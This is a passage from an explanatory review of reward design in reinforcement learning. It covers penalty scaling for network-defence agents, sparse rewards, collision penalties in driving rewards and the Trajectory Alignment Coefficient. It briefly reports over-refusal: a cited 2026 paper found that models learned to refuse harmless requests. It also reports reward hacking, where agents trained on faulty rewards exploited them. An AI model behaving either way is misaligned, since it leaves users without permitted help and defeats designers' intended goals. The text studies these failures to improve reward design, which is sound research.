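Dividing every penalty by ten keeps the ratios between them the same, so the best policy does not change. With the smaller penalties, the defenders took longer to reach the same score against B-line as with the original ones, and they lost 2.6 times as many points against Meander. The result against Meander is a learning failure, and more training would probably not have fixed it, since none of the defenders improved significantly after 50,000 episodes.

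The defenders trained on the smaller penalties coped fairly well with the start of Meander's attack. In 30-step episodes they lost 7.1 points, while those trained on the original penalties lost 5.6. After the first 30 steps they lost about half a point per step, three times as much as the defenders trained on the original penalties. Their scores varied little between episodes, so the losses were steady rather than the result of occasional disasters. A defender would lose about that much if it let Meander keep the four user hosts other than User 0 and restored some machine every ten steps, although the published scores aren't enough to confirm that this happened.

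Bates and colleagues attribute the slower learning to a signal too weak to learn from efficiently. This could also explain why the attacker mattered. Meander tries to take every user host before moving on, so much of what the defender needs to learn comes from the smallest penalty, now only 0.01 points. B-line heads for the servers, where the penalties are larger. Another possible cause is the small bonus that PPO's objective includes for keeping the choice of actions varied. The weight of this bonus was the same in all four versions, so unless the software rescales its estimates, dividing the penalties by ten makes the bonus ten times as large relative to them.

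The uneven scale is a less clean test because it also changes the goal. It keeps the penalty for a lost user host at 0.1 points and multiplies the larger ones by ten. If the restore penalty rose too, as the list of values implies, restoring a user host would have to prevent 100 steps of infection to offset its 10-point penalty, even without discounting. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, the avoided penalties would always total less than 10 points. A defender that learned this reward perfectly might therefore neglect user hosts, and would then score badly on the original penalties. The scores of −43.7 and −42.2 are almost the same, although only one of the two rewards kept the original ratios between penalties.

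Another experiment in the same paper changed the goal by adding a bonus of 0.1 or 1 to every step in which the reward would otherwise have been zero. With the larger bonus, restoring a single infected user host makes up for its penalty in about two steps instead of ten, because a clean network then earns a point per step. Yet these defenders finished within about 0.2 points of the original scores against both attackers. How much a change alters the trade-offs in the reward is therefore a poor guide to how much it will affect a trained defender.

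### Five rewards in Yawning Titan

In 2026 Bates and colleagues compared five reward functions in Yawning Titan on machines connected in a line. They trained 375 defenders per reward, 25 for each combination of network size (2 to 50 nodes) and order of play. The table gives the average ground truth score for PPO defenders that could scan, restore and place decoys.

| Training reward | Rule at each step | Ground truth score | 95% interval |
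|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | +1 if the network is clean, −1 if every node is lost | 2.00 | 1.38–2.63 |
| Clean-network | +1 if the network is clean | 2.69 | 2.02–3.36 |
| Per-node with action penalties | −1 per lost node, −0.5 per restore, −0.25 per decoy | 6.21 | 5.10–7.32 |
| Per-node | −1 per lost node | 6.29 | 5.14–7.44 |
| Total-defeat | −1 if every node is lost | 10.29 | 9.10–11.47 |

The per-node reward's average was about as poor without action penalties as with them, so a badly translated penalty can't explain most of the gap between the dense rewards and the two best sparse ones.

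This result has limits. The action penalties were mild. The penalty for a restore was offset within half a step, compared with ten steps for a user host in CAGE 2. The result also depended on the algorithm. With DQN, adding the penalties raised the average number of compromised nodes from 3.80 to 5.44. The whole increase came from the 50-node networks, where the average rose from 11.1 to 20.6. On the smaller networks, the penalties had no effect or helped slightly.

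Some of the published figures for the reward with action penalties are inconsistent. Its PPO score on five-node networks is listed as 8.73, which is impossible because only five nodes can be compromised. The breakdowns by network size and by order of play both average about 7.6, not the overall average of 6.21, and two of the three scores by order of play are above the upper limits of their confidence intervals. A five-node score of about 1.65 would make the size breakdown match the overall average. The overall average is the safer figure because it lies inside its confidence interval. The detailed results for 50 nodes are also usable, since the faulty entry doesn't affect them and they agree with the 50-node score in the size breakdown.

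The 50-node networks are still worth examining because they account for more than half of every average in the table above. For each fixed order of play, Bates and colleagues counted how many of the 25 runs reached the best possible score.

| Training reward | Attacker first: score | Optimal runs | Defender first: score | Optimal runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 0.90 | 25 | 0.81 | 24 |
| Clean-network | 0.90 | 25 | 1.36 | 23 |
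| Per-node with action penalties | 10.05 | 0 | 6.71 | 0 |
| Per-node | 12.53 | 0 | 8.42 | 0 |
| Total-defeat | 22.84 | 0 | 24.33 | 0 |

The few failures under the sparse rewards were severe. When the defender moved first, the best possible score was 0, so the one combined-reward run that missed it must have left about 20 nodes compromised on average. With the alternating order of moves, every reward did badly on networks of this size. The combined reward scored best, at 18.0, and the dense rewards scored above 31.

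### Why the dense rewards failed

The per-node reward is almost a copy of the ground truth score, so it probably set the right goal. When the attacker moves first, restoring the entry node at every step earns the highest possible return under both the clean-network and per-node rewards. Yet with 50 nodes, all 25 defenders trained with the clean-network reward reached the best score, and none trained with the per-node reward did.

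The same reasoning applies when the reward includes action penalties. Restoring a node at every step would lose 50 points per episode. The trained defenders averaged about ten compromised nodes, and since a restore fixes only one, at least nine on average were still compromised at the end of a step, which loses more than 900 points per episode. This is a learning failure because training missed a policy that scores far better under the same reward.

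The best individual scores suggest one reason. On 50 nodes with the attacker moving first, the best defender under each of the dense rewards scored 1.89. An attacker that permanently holds the first node and takes the second in 90% of steps would produce a score of about 1.9, so these defenders had probably given up the entry node and defended the next one instead. Under the per-node reward, giving up the entry node loses only about 1 point per step, compared with up to 50 when the attacker holds the whole network, so the defender has little left to gain by improving. The clean-network reward gives no credit for holding the second node.

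Sparse rewards did not consistently lead to restraint. In MiniCAGE, clean-network defenders restored less often than those trained on the standard penalties. In Yawning Titan with the attacker moving first, both groups trained to keep the network clean restored in all 100 steps, while per-node defenders restored in 88 and those with action penalties in 81. When the defender moved first, clean-network defenders placed decoys in 99 steps and restored less than once per episode, because a decoy blocks the attack. They used the milder action when it also worked better, so a designer who wants restraint for its own sake still has to specify it in some way.

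### Positive and negative rewards

The three rewards that did badly in Yawning Titan consist entirely of penalties, and the two that did well include a positive reward. However, two tests by Bates and colleagues show that the sign was not the main cause. They first lowered the clean-network reward by one point, so that a clean network earned 0 and any other state −1. On ten nodes with decoys and a fixed order of play, all 50 runs were still optimal. They also made the per-node reward positive by giving 1 point for each clean node. When the attacker moved first, defenders trained with this reward averaged 1.64 compromised nodes, compared with 1.82 for the original per-node reward and 0.90 for the clean-network reward.

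Lowering the reward by one point did have some effect, however, through the learning software. On ten nodes without decoys and with the defender moving first, the clean-network reward produced 10 optimal runs out of 25, and the lowered version produced 20. The likely cause is PPO's shared limit on its updates. After the researchers separated the updates and tuned the settings, both versions reached 25 out of 25.

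The size of the constant determines how far PPO's estimates of future reward, which start near zero, have to move. If a designer subtracts a constant c from the clean-network reward, a network that the attacker has overrun and will keep has the value

$$V = -\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

Bates and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.92 here, so V is −12.5 when c = 1. With the original reward, c is 0, so the estimate for an overrun network starts out correct.

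This problem should be much worse with the per-node reward, which subtracts 50 points per step when a 50-node network is fully compromised, so the estimates would have to fall by thousands of points. Bates and colleagues published results from the modified software only for versions of the clean-network reward, so nobody knows how much of the dense rewards' disadvantage the modification would remove. It would probably not remove all of the disadvantage, because DQN has no separate policy update to shrink, and its per-node defenders still averaged 3.80 compromised nodes, against 1.48 for the clean-network reward and 1.12 for the combined one.

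The modified software was sometimes worse. With decoys and the alternating order of moves, the clean-network score on ten nodes rose from 0.99 to 2.69 compromised nodes. The researchers changed the settings and the update rule together, so it is unclear from their results which change helped in one case and hurt in the other.

### When the reward stops arriving

The total-defeat reward is also sparse, and it performed worst. An attacker that succeeds in 90% of steps needs about 56 uninterrupted steps to take all 50 nodes. Even a poor defender can delay the attacker long enough to last the 100-step episode, and then it no longer receives the penalty. Bates and colleagues point out that the signal fades as the defender improves, leaving it less to learn from.

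This reward lacks signal, and it also treats 49 compromised nodes the same as none. Better training would not have helped the defenders that earned a perfect return while the attacker held much of the network, because their return could not improve, so the reward is misspecified in this case.

The total-defeat penalty was useful as a supplement to the clean-network reward. In the version without decoys, adding it lowered the average number of compromised nodes from 4.58 to 1.97. A defender that rarely sees a clean network can still learn to avoid total defeat, and the bonus for a clean network then encourages further improvement.

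The clean-network reward also has a weakness. On 50 nodes without decoys and with the defender moving first, it left 12.7 nodes compromised, compared with 8.3 for the per-node reward and 14.3 for the combined reward. *Less is more?* attributes the poor result to the order of play, because the network can end a step clean only when the attacker does nothing, which happens in one step out of ten. An untrained defender choosing at random among 50 restores and a scan would pick the right node about once in 51 tries, and would then receive a reward only one time in ten.

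How much this mattered depended on network size. The clean-network reward was still ahead with five nodes, at 1.06 against 1.33 (lower is better), but behind with ten, at 3.91 against 1.76. The improvement from 10 to 25 optimal runs was also with ten nodes, so at least in that setting, the sparse reward's poor results were a learning failure that better software and settings could fix. Even on 50 nodes, two clean-network runs and three combined runs found the best policy while no dense run did, so the sparse rewards were more likely to produce an excellent defender despite their worse average.

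Bates and colleagues conclude that a sparse reward has to match the goal and that the agent has to encounter the reward often during training. They don't claim that sparse rewards are always better. In network defence, the second condition is easy to meet if episodes start with a clean or nearly clean network.

A different starting point would remove this advantage. Suppose an episode in Yawning Titan began with all 50 nodes compromised and no decoys. The defender could restore one node per step, and the attacker would retake one in nine steps out of ten. Even a very good defender would gain only about a net ten nodes in 100 steps. The network would never be clean, so the clean-network reward would be zero throughout, while the per-node reward would at least reflect each gain. To train a defender to recover a network after a successful attack, a designer should therefore probably choose a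 denser reward or add potential-based shaping to the sparse one.

### What stronger optimisation does

Training harder can remedy a learning failure, but it can make matters worse when the reward is misspecified.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments from 2022 in which Pan and colleagues built faulty rewards by hand for several environments. Most of these rewards led to reward hacking. Some gave the right concerns the wrong weights, much as a badly chosen restore penalty would. More capable agents, such as those with larger neural networks or longer training, often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. In some cases the agent's behaviour changed abruptly once its capability passed a certain level, so a designer who tested only weaker agents would have had no warning.

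Karwowski and colleagues then measured how common this is. They generated small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, and drew a true reward at random for each. They mixed it with a second random reward to produce faulty versions at various distances from the true one. As they increased the pressure to optimise the faulty reward, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Because the rewards were drawn at random, this figure can't be used to predict how often the same would happen with penalties chosen by experts. It also excludes cases where the true return never rose, so the other 80.7% of experiments weren't necessarily safe.

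Their explanation is geometric. Let η(s, a) be the discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. The return is then a weighted sum:

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^{\pi}(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are these counts, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in the same space. Training on a faulty reward moves the point in that reward's direction, which also raises the true return if the directions of the faulty and true rewards are less than 90 degrees apart. When the point reaches a face of the solid, it can only move along that face. This still increases the faulty return but may reduce the true one.

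A restore penalty that is too high could help a defender early in training and harm it later. At first the defender restores many machines that don't need it, and cutting those restores improves both its score and its service to users. Once only useful restores remain, if the penalty exceeds the benefit they add to the reward, the defender can raise its score by cutting them too, which weakens the defence.

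Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping in time. It requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the faulty reward R₁ and the true one. Training should stop at the first policy for which

$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_1 \rVert$$

The left side is the gain in return per unit of change in behaviour, and MR₁ is the part of the reward that behaviour can affect. In the experiments, the rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also requires someone to know how wrong the reward might be, which for a hand-set penalty means asking the expert for another number.

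More recent work relates the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of human judgement behind a reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study language models trained on rewards that other models have learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. They prove that the improvement in true quality is at most roughly

$$\Delta \lesssim \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

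Here σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds log(pM), further optimisation can't raise the ceiling and may exploit errors in the learned reward. More data raises the ceiling only slowly. If every answer is relevant, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and raises the ceiling by about 41%. Experiments using a large model in place of human judges closely fitted the predicted pattern.

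The formula doesn't apply directly to a security expert's penalties, because nobody estimated them from a large set of comparisons. If anything, a penalty based on one remark about disruption rests on less evidence than the smallest of those datasets provides. That would be a reason to be cautious about optimising it hard, though no one has worked out a comparable limit for hand-set rewards.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same divergence in models that process both images and text. The reward rose during training while the gap between it and an independent standard widened. When the reward penalised one kind of mistake more than another, models learned to refuse harmless requests. The paper also discusses whether training created such behaviour or failed to correct it, which researchers can determine only by comparing the model with its earlier version.

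Designers of network defenders can make a similar comparison by tracking the training reward and an independent measure as training improves. If the reward rises while the independent measure gets worse, the reward is probably misspecified. If both improve, the earlier defender had a learning problem, but the reward may still be wrong, because training on a faulty reward often improves both at first.

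Published studies seldom provide enough information for this check. In the review by McFadden and colleagues, 28 of 66 papers gave no evidence that training had settled on a stable policy, and another 19 gave only partial evidence. The reviewers also trained MiniCAGE defenders with four groups of settings, 20 runs each, changing one setting at a time from the defaults. Final scores differed widely, and two of the four groups were still improving after 2.5 million steps. One had a different discount factor, which also alters the exchange rates. The other differed from the defaults only in its learning rate, so a reader who saw its score at that point could easily have blamed the penalties.

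## Testing penalties against human preferences in autonomous driving

Designers can check some penalties without training an agent. They describe two outcomes that people would rank the same way, calculate the return for each, and see whether the preferred outcome has the higher return. Such agreement is hard to find in network defence, because experts may disagree about how many lost servers are as bad as one factory stoppage. In driving, some rankings are nearly unanimous, since almost anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it on a trip that ends in a crash.

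In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used comparisons of this kind to review 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten closely and needed help from their authors, because only one paper fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

### A crash or a parked car

For each reward function, the researchers compared the return from a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with the return from staying parked. They left out one of the ten papers because collisions appeared to be impossible in its task. Of the other nine reward functions, seven gave the crash the higher return. One of the seven came from a 2018 paper by Jaritz and colleagues about a racing video game, to which real-world safety standards don't apply. Without it, the count is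 six out of eight.

The table shows five of the nine.

| Task and year | Penalty for a collision | Return: crash halfway | Return: parked | Return: full trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, 2017 | up to 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving, 2018 | 100 (hitting a vehicle) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Crossing an intersection, 2018 | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
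| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

These returns are estimates. Knox and colleagues assumed a route length and speed where the papers gave none, and summed the rewards without discounting. Their appendix gives −515.71 for the crash in the crowd, which is the return for a collision at zero speed. The −2,342 in the table follows from their stated assumptions and matches their later results.

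The 2017 reward function comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for a collision that wrecks the car, so a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress offsets the wreck. It deducts 2 points, 100,000 times as much, for veering fully into the opposite lane.

The 100-point penalty in the 2018 city-driving paper is weaker than it looks, because the reward function also gives a point for each km/h of speed every tenth of a second. A car travelling at 60 km/h therefore recovers the penalty in less than 0.2 seconds. The roundabout and intersection papers both set the penalty at 10 points. This is weak on the roundabout, where the car earns up to 5 points every tenth of a second for its speed, but strong at the intersection, where it earns a single point for getting across.

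Most of the papers used discounting in training, but this would not help the reward functions that give rewards for speed or distance. Those rewards come before the crash, so discounting shrinks them less than it shrinks the crash penalty.

Knox and colleagues also found hints about how to drive, a form of reward shaping, in 13 of the 19 publications. One reward function penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. Of the eight papers with hints that they studied closely, none separated the hints from the true objective or guaranteed that the hints left the best policy unchanged.

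### From a penalty to kilometres per collision

Passing the parked-car test is a low bar, because it only requires a certain crash to score below staying at home. Real trips carry a small risk of a crash, and a reward function also determines how much risk is acceptable. Knox and colleagues calculate this from the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

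$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

At this indifference point, the car completes p/(1 − p) successful trips for each crash. Each crash also ends a trip halfway, so for trips of length L,

$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) L$$

Suppose a reward function gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 100 points for a collision, and every trip is 10 km long. A successful trip earns 10 points, a crash halfway earns 5 − 100 = −95, and a parked car earns 0. If p is the probability of a successful trip, driving and staying parked earn the same on average when 10p − 95(1 − p) = 0. This gives p = 95/105, or about 0.905, which means 9.5 successful trips for each crash and (9.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 100 km per collision. A car that crashes once every 101 km therefore scores higher than one that stays parked.

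When a parked car earns nothing and driving earns a fixed reward per kilometre, dividing the collision penalty by that reward gives the number of kilometres per collision at which driving and parking score the same on average. A designer can also use this calculation to set the penalty. If people would accept no more than one crash in a million kilometres and driving earns one point per kilometre, the penalty has to be a million points.

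Only the reward functions in the intersection and crowd papers have an indifference point, meaning a distance per collision at which driving and staying parked score the same. It is 0.11 km in the intersection paper and 1.02 km in the crowd paper. Under the other seven reward functions, driving scores higher than staying parked even if every trip ends in a crash.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues used police-reported crash rates for American drivers. They estimated the rate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old by multiplying the crash rate for that age group by 37, a published estimate of the added risk from alcohol. All nine reward functions would allow more crashes per kilometre than that, and the strictest, from the crowd paper, would allow about 2,000 times as many.

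The comparison is rough because the crowd task covers 40 metres at about walking pace, and police reports leave out many minor collisions. The penalty in that paper also rises with the square of the speed, so it would be much larger on an ordinary road. If the collision happens at 50 km/h and every other assumption stays the same, the indifference point rises to about 87 km per collision. That is still far below the roughly 2,000 km that the researchers estimate a drunk teenager drives between crashes.

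The result also depends on how the parked car is scored. In the crowd task, Knox and colleagues deducted 0.1 points per step from the parked car until a two-minute limit, for a total of −120. If the parked car lost no points, even a perfect drive, at −31.4, would score lower than staying parked, and no crash rate would be low enough to justify driving. A designer using this test therefore has to decide how to score a declined trip.

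### Why designers keep the penalty low

A practical argument for small collision penalties is that large ones teach an untrained car not to move. The car crashes constantly at first, so it scores better by staying still, but then it can't improve. In the example above, an untrained car that crashes once per kilometre would lose 99 points per kilometre. With a penalty of half a point, it would gain points by driving from the start.

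A low penalty therefore makes learning easier by changing the goal. Designers who tune rewards by trial and error will quickly notice if the car doesn't move, but they may never realise that the reward allows a crash every few kilometres.

Knox and colleagues reply that no fixed low penalty can be right for long, because the penalty needed to discourage crashes without deterring the car from driving depends on how well it already drives. They suggest giving the car a good starting policy, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. In the example, the penalty could start at half a point and reach 100 once the car was driving well over 100 km between crashes. The final reward would then express the real goal. They did not test this schedule, and they leave it to future research to show that such methods work.

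### Driving rewards after the review

The ten papers appeared between 2017 and 2020. Reward design for driving has changed since then, but not always as Knox and colleagues recommended. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found that most of the reward functions they examined still added their terms together, and that many used a fixed, hand-set collision penalty regardless of the crash's severity. They point out that a car facing a blocked road may score higher by hitting the obstacle than by waiting, if the total penalty for lost time exceeds the collision penalty. Apart from the manual checks by Knox and colleagues, they found no comprehensive framework for validating a driving reward.

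Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) openly accept the argument for low penalties in *CaRL*, an influential newer design. Their reward function gives the car up to 100 points for completing its route and reduces what it earns while it breaks softer rules such as the speed limit. A collision ends the episode and subtracts 1 point. They kept that penalty small so that, early in training, a car that started to drive would not score lower than one that stayed parked. A car that crashes halfway earns about 49 points and a parked car earns 0, so this reward function would fail the parked-car test.

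The reward deters crashes because a crash forfeits the points for the rest of the route. The highest return requires finishing without a crash, so the reward favours safe driving whenever a safe trip is possible. It favours the wrong choice when every available way of driving is dangerous, for instance in thick fog. The deterrent also weakens as the car completes more of the route. A crash at the start loses 101 points, but one with 1% of the route left loses only 2.

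This design produced much better drivers than Roach, an earlier system trained on a sum of several dense rewards. CaRL's cars had about a seventh as many collisions with other vehicles, although they also trained on 30 times as much data. When both rewards were tested with 10 million training steps and the better of two batch sizes for each, the simulator's driving scores differed only slightly, at 38 against 34. Jaeger and colleagues also describe a fault in the Roach reward that comparing two drives could have exposed. The car earned points for standing still at a red light, so it sometimes learned to wait through a green light for the next red one.

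Other recent reward functions pass the parked-car test but still allow frequent crashes. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a car earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision. A car that crashes and never reaches its goal therefore scores below one that stays parked, but three successful trips for every four crashes score the same as staying parked. The episode also continues after a collision, so a car that crashes once and then arrives still gains 0.25 points.

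*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses a collision penalty that grows with speed and varies at random between training runs of the simulation. A collision at 10 metres per second loses between 1 and 4 points, and reaching the goal earns 1. If each trip has one goal and we ignore the smaller reward terms, one such crash cancels the reward from one to four successful trips.

Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, also draw the weight of the collision penalty at random and give it to the car as an input. A crash at 10 metres per second loses between 0 and 2 points, and each waypoint earns 0.25. They wanted the simulation to include different kinds of drivers, so a reckless one is not necessarily a mistake. But anyone putting such a car on the road would still have to choose the weight. Even at the strictest setting, a car that passed more than eight waypoints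 before crashing at that speed could score higher than a parked one.

Some designers have tried to keep rewards for progress from offsetting a crash. In *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), a collision at any point in a 3.2-second stretch of driving replaces the entire return for that stretch with −5. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a collision penalty large enough to outweigh every other aim, combined with a penalty for unnecessary stops to keep the car from becoming too cautious. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) automates part of the check, using software to search a formal model of the car and its rewards for any sequence of events in which comfort and progress compensate for a collision. If the software finds none, that result holds only for the model, which may differ from the simulator or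 the road.

These papers show that faults of the kind Knox and colleagues found persisted after their review. The papers aren't a representative sample, so they can't establish whether the proportion of faulty reward functions has fallen.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Comparing two outcomes gives a yes-or-no answer about one pair. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extended the idea to a score for a whole set of comparisons, which they call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is a record of the states and actions in one run, such as a single drive. A person ranks several trajectories, the designer calculates the return of each one under a proposed reward function, and the coefficient measures how well the two orders agree:

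$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs the person and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs with equal returns that the person did not consider equal, and Y₀ is the number of pairs with different returns that the person considered equal. The coefficient is 1 when the orders agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

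The driving example gives a successful trip 10 points, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option, a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash, has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, whereas most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs formed by these four options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

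The score is 0.67 because one pair is in the wrong order, and that pair matters most for safety. The coefficient gives every pair the same weight, so reversing the order of two almost identical safe drives would lower it just as much.

The score also depends on which trajectories the person compares. Lowering the return of a crash to −91 would rank the gamble below staying parked and raise the coefficient to 1. But a gamble with a 5% chance of a crash would still have an expected return of almost 5 points, well above staying parked. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing trajectories that show clearly different behaviour. In their test on a small grid world, scores from 12 trajectories closely tracked scores from 1,200. But crashes are rare in competent driving, so a small random sample of drives might not contain any.

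The coefficient stays the same if a designer multiplies all rewards by a positive number. In tasks without a fixed end, it also stays the same under potential-based shaping if the trajectories in each comparison have the same starting conditions. A measure of the goal should behave this way, but as a result the coefficient can't detect a reward that is merely hard to learn from. The CAGE 2 penalties divided by ten would get the same score as the originals, although defenders trained on the smaller penalties did much worse against Meander.

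### Tests with reward designers

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between reward functions. They showed 11 reinforcement learning practitioners an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and asked them to pick the reward function in each pair that matched it better. The trajectories came from a grid world where the agent has to find food and water and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants chose with the reward functions alone, with the coefficient added, and with both the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings.

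| | Reward functions only | With the coefficient | With the coefficient and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that led to better-trained agents | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Reported workload (1 to 7) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |

Without the coefficient, 55% of participants did no better than chance, even though the reward function had only a few terms. Three participants made no mistakes without it. People also took about half as long on average with the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measured time excluded producing the ranking.

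The researchers in this study generated the expert's ranking from the task's own measure of success instead of asking a real person, so the preferences were correct by construction. The participants also only had to choose between finished reward functions, which is easier than setting the numbers themselves.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) addressed both points in a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked another 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips by hand. All the participants could see the returns their weights gave to each pair, but only six also saw the coefficient.

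Agents trained on the final weights from the group with the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the group without it. The group with the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload. Since the other group could have counted the disagreements themselves, the benefit apparently came from the single running total. The difference in landings was statistically significant, but its true size is very uncertain because the groups had six and five members, with standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points.

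Even with the coefficient, people found the task laborious. They adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. Their results were also much worse than those from the simulator's standard reward function, which led to a successful landing every time.

The researchers therefore also trained a program to find the weights, using a smooth version of the coefficient as its target. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, they gave it comparisons that favoured either timid or aggressive driving. It learned a collision penalty of 2.4 for timid driving and close to zero for aggressive driving, compared with 0.5 in the default reward. Cars trained on the timid version had fewer collisions but finished further back than those trained on the default reward.

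### Errors in the stated preferences

A collision penalty near zero was the right result for the aggressive comparisons, because the method reproduces whatever preferences it is given. The coefficient also relies on stated preferences, and Muslimani and colleagues warn that it may mislead designers if these don't reflect what the person believes.

Random labelling errors are less of a problem than consistent ones. For an idealised form of the smooth coefficient, Muslimani and colleagues prove that mistaken labels don't change the best reward function if each comparison is more likely to be right than wrong and some available reward function fits all the true preferences. The result doesn't cover errors that a person makes every time. Someone judging short video clips might consistently prefer a smooth drive that passes too close to a cyclist over a safer one with sudden braking, and collecting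 more comparisons would only reinforce the mistake.

The preferences can also come from an AI model. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used a variant of the coefficient to discard unpromising reward functions before training, based on comparisons made by a model that watched the races. A high score then means agreement with that model, whose judgement also needs checking.

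The same caution would apply in network defence. A security expert who overestimates how disruptive it is to restore a machine would rank episodes with few restores too highly, and a reward function that penalises restores too heavily could then get a perfect score.

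## Revising penalties by trial and error, inference and language models

Designers usually discover a bad penalty by training an agent on a weighted sum and watching what it does. They then change the weights and train again. Knox and colleagues asked the driving teams in their review how they had designed their rewards, and all eight that answered had worked this way. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

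Trial and error catches gross mistakes. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving rewards, probably because designers had noticed and removed them. But the designer sees only how one algorithm behaves after a certain amount of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers train the final agent for longer than the agents they used to tune the reward, so it may behave in ways they didn't see while tuning.

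### Thirty experts and a simple task

Booth and colleagues gave 30 people an hour to design a reward for a very simple task. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. The task was the food-and-water grid that Muslimani and colleagues later used to test their coefficient, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is free of hunger only on steps when it has just eaten. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it must then return to the water before it can eat again. The goal is to be free of hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible.

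Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have matched the goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of participants added hints to the reward.

The researchers worked out the best policy under each submitted reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when the food and water were in opposite corners. The other 16 (53%) were therefore misspecified for at least one layout.

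The main cause was that 83% of participants ranked the four conditions and chose numbers to match. One gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for being only thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry and 1 for being neither. These rewards can make drinking forever and never eating the best policy, even though their order looks sensible. In the smaller of the two grids, the food can be nine steps from the water. An agent that reaches the food eats for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, earning about 10 points, and then loses about 9 on the walk back. If it stays at the water, it earns 0.3 points on most steps and avoids the walk. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate over time.

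Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, where a designer tunes a reward to one algorithm and the reward then works badly with others. Of 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had dropped a reward that did clearly better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them dropped a reward that kept an agent free of hunger for about 138,000 of a million training steps, and submitted one that did so for about 1,000 with the same algorithm. The researchers didn't check whether the submitted reward worked better with the participant's own algorithm, so the 68% probably includes some people who simply chose a worse reward rather than overfitting.

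Their computer experiments, in which they trained agents on 5,196 rewards at two learning rates, are better evidence of overfitting. They ranked the rewards at each learning rate by how well the agents did at the real task. The learning rate doesn't change the goal, but the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.11, where 1 would mean identical order. For 107 rewards written by the participants, the correlation between PPO and a refined version of DQN was −0.04. If the same holds in network defence, penalties that a designer has tuned until PPO behaves well may work poorly for DQN. But the experiments used a single toy task whose true objective was known exactly.

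### When to change the numbers

Knox and colleagues accept two reasons for changing a reward after watching an agent. The designer may be adjusting a shaping reward that is separate from the true reward, or may have learned something about the goal from the agent's behaviour.

Suppose a trained defender never restores one office computer. If the factory's staff see this and realise that the computer holds the payroll, raising the penalty for losing it corrects the goal. If they were happy with the old penalty and the designer raises it only because PPO is slow to learn, the higher penalty helps it learn but no longer matches what the staff want.

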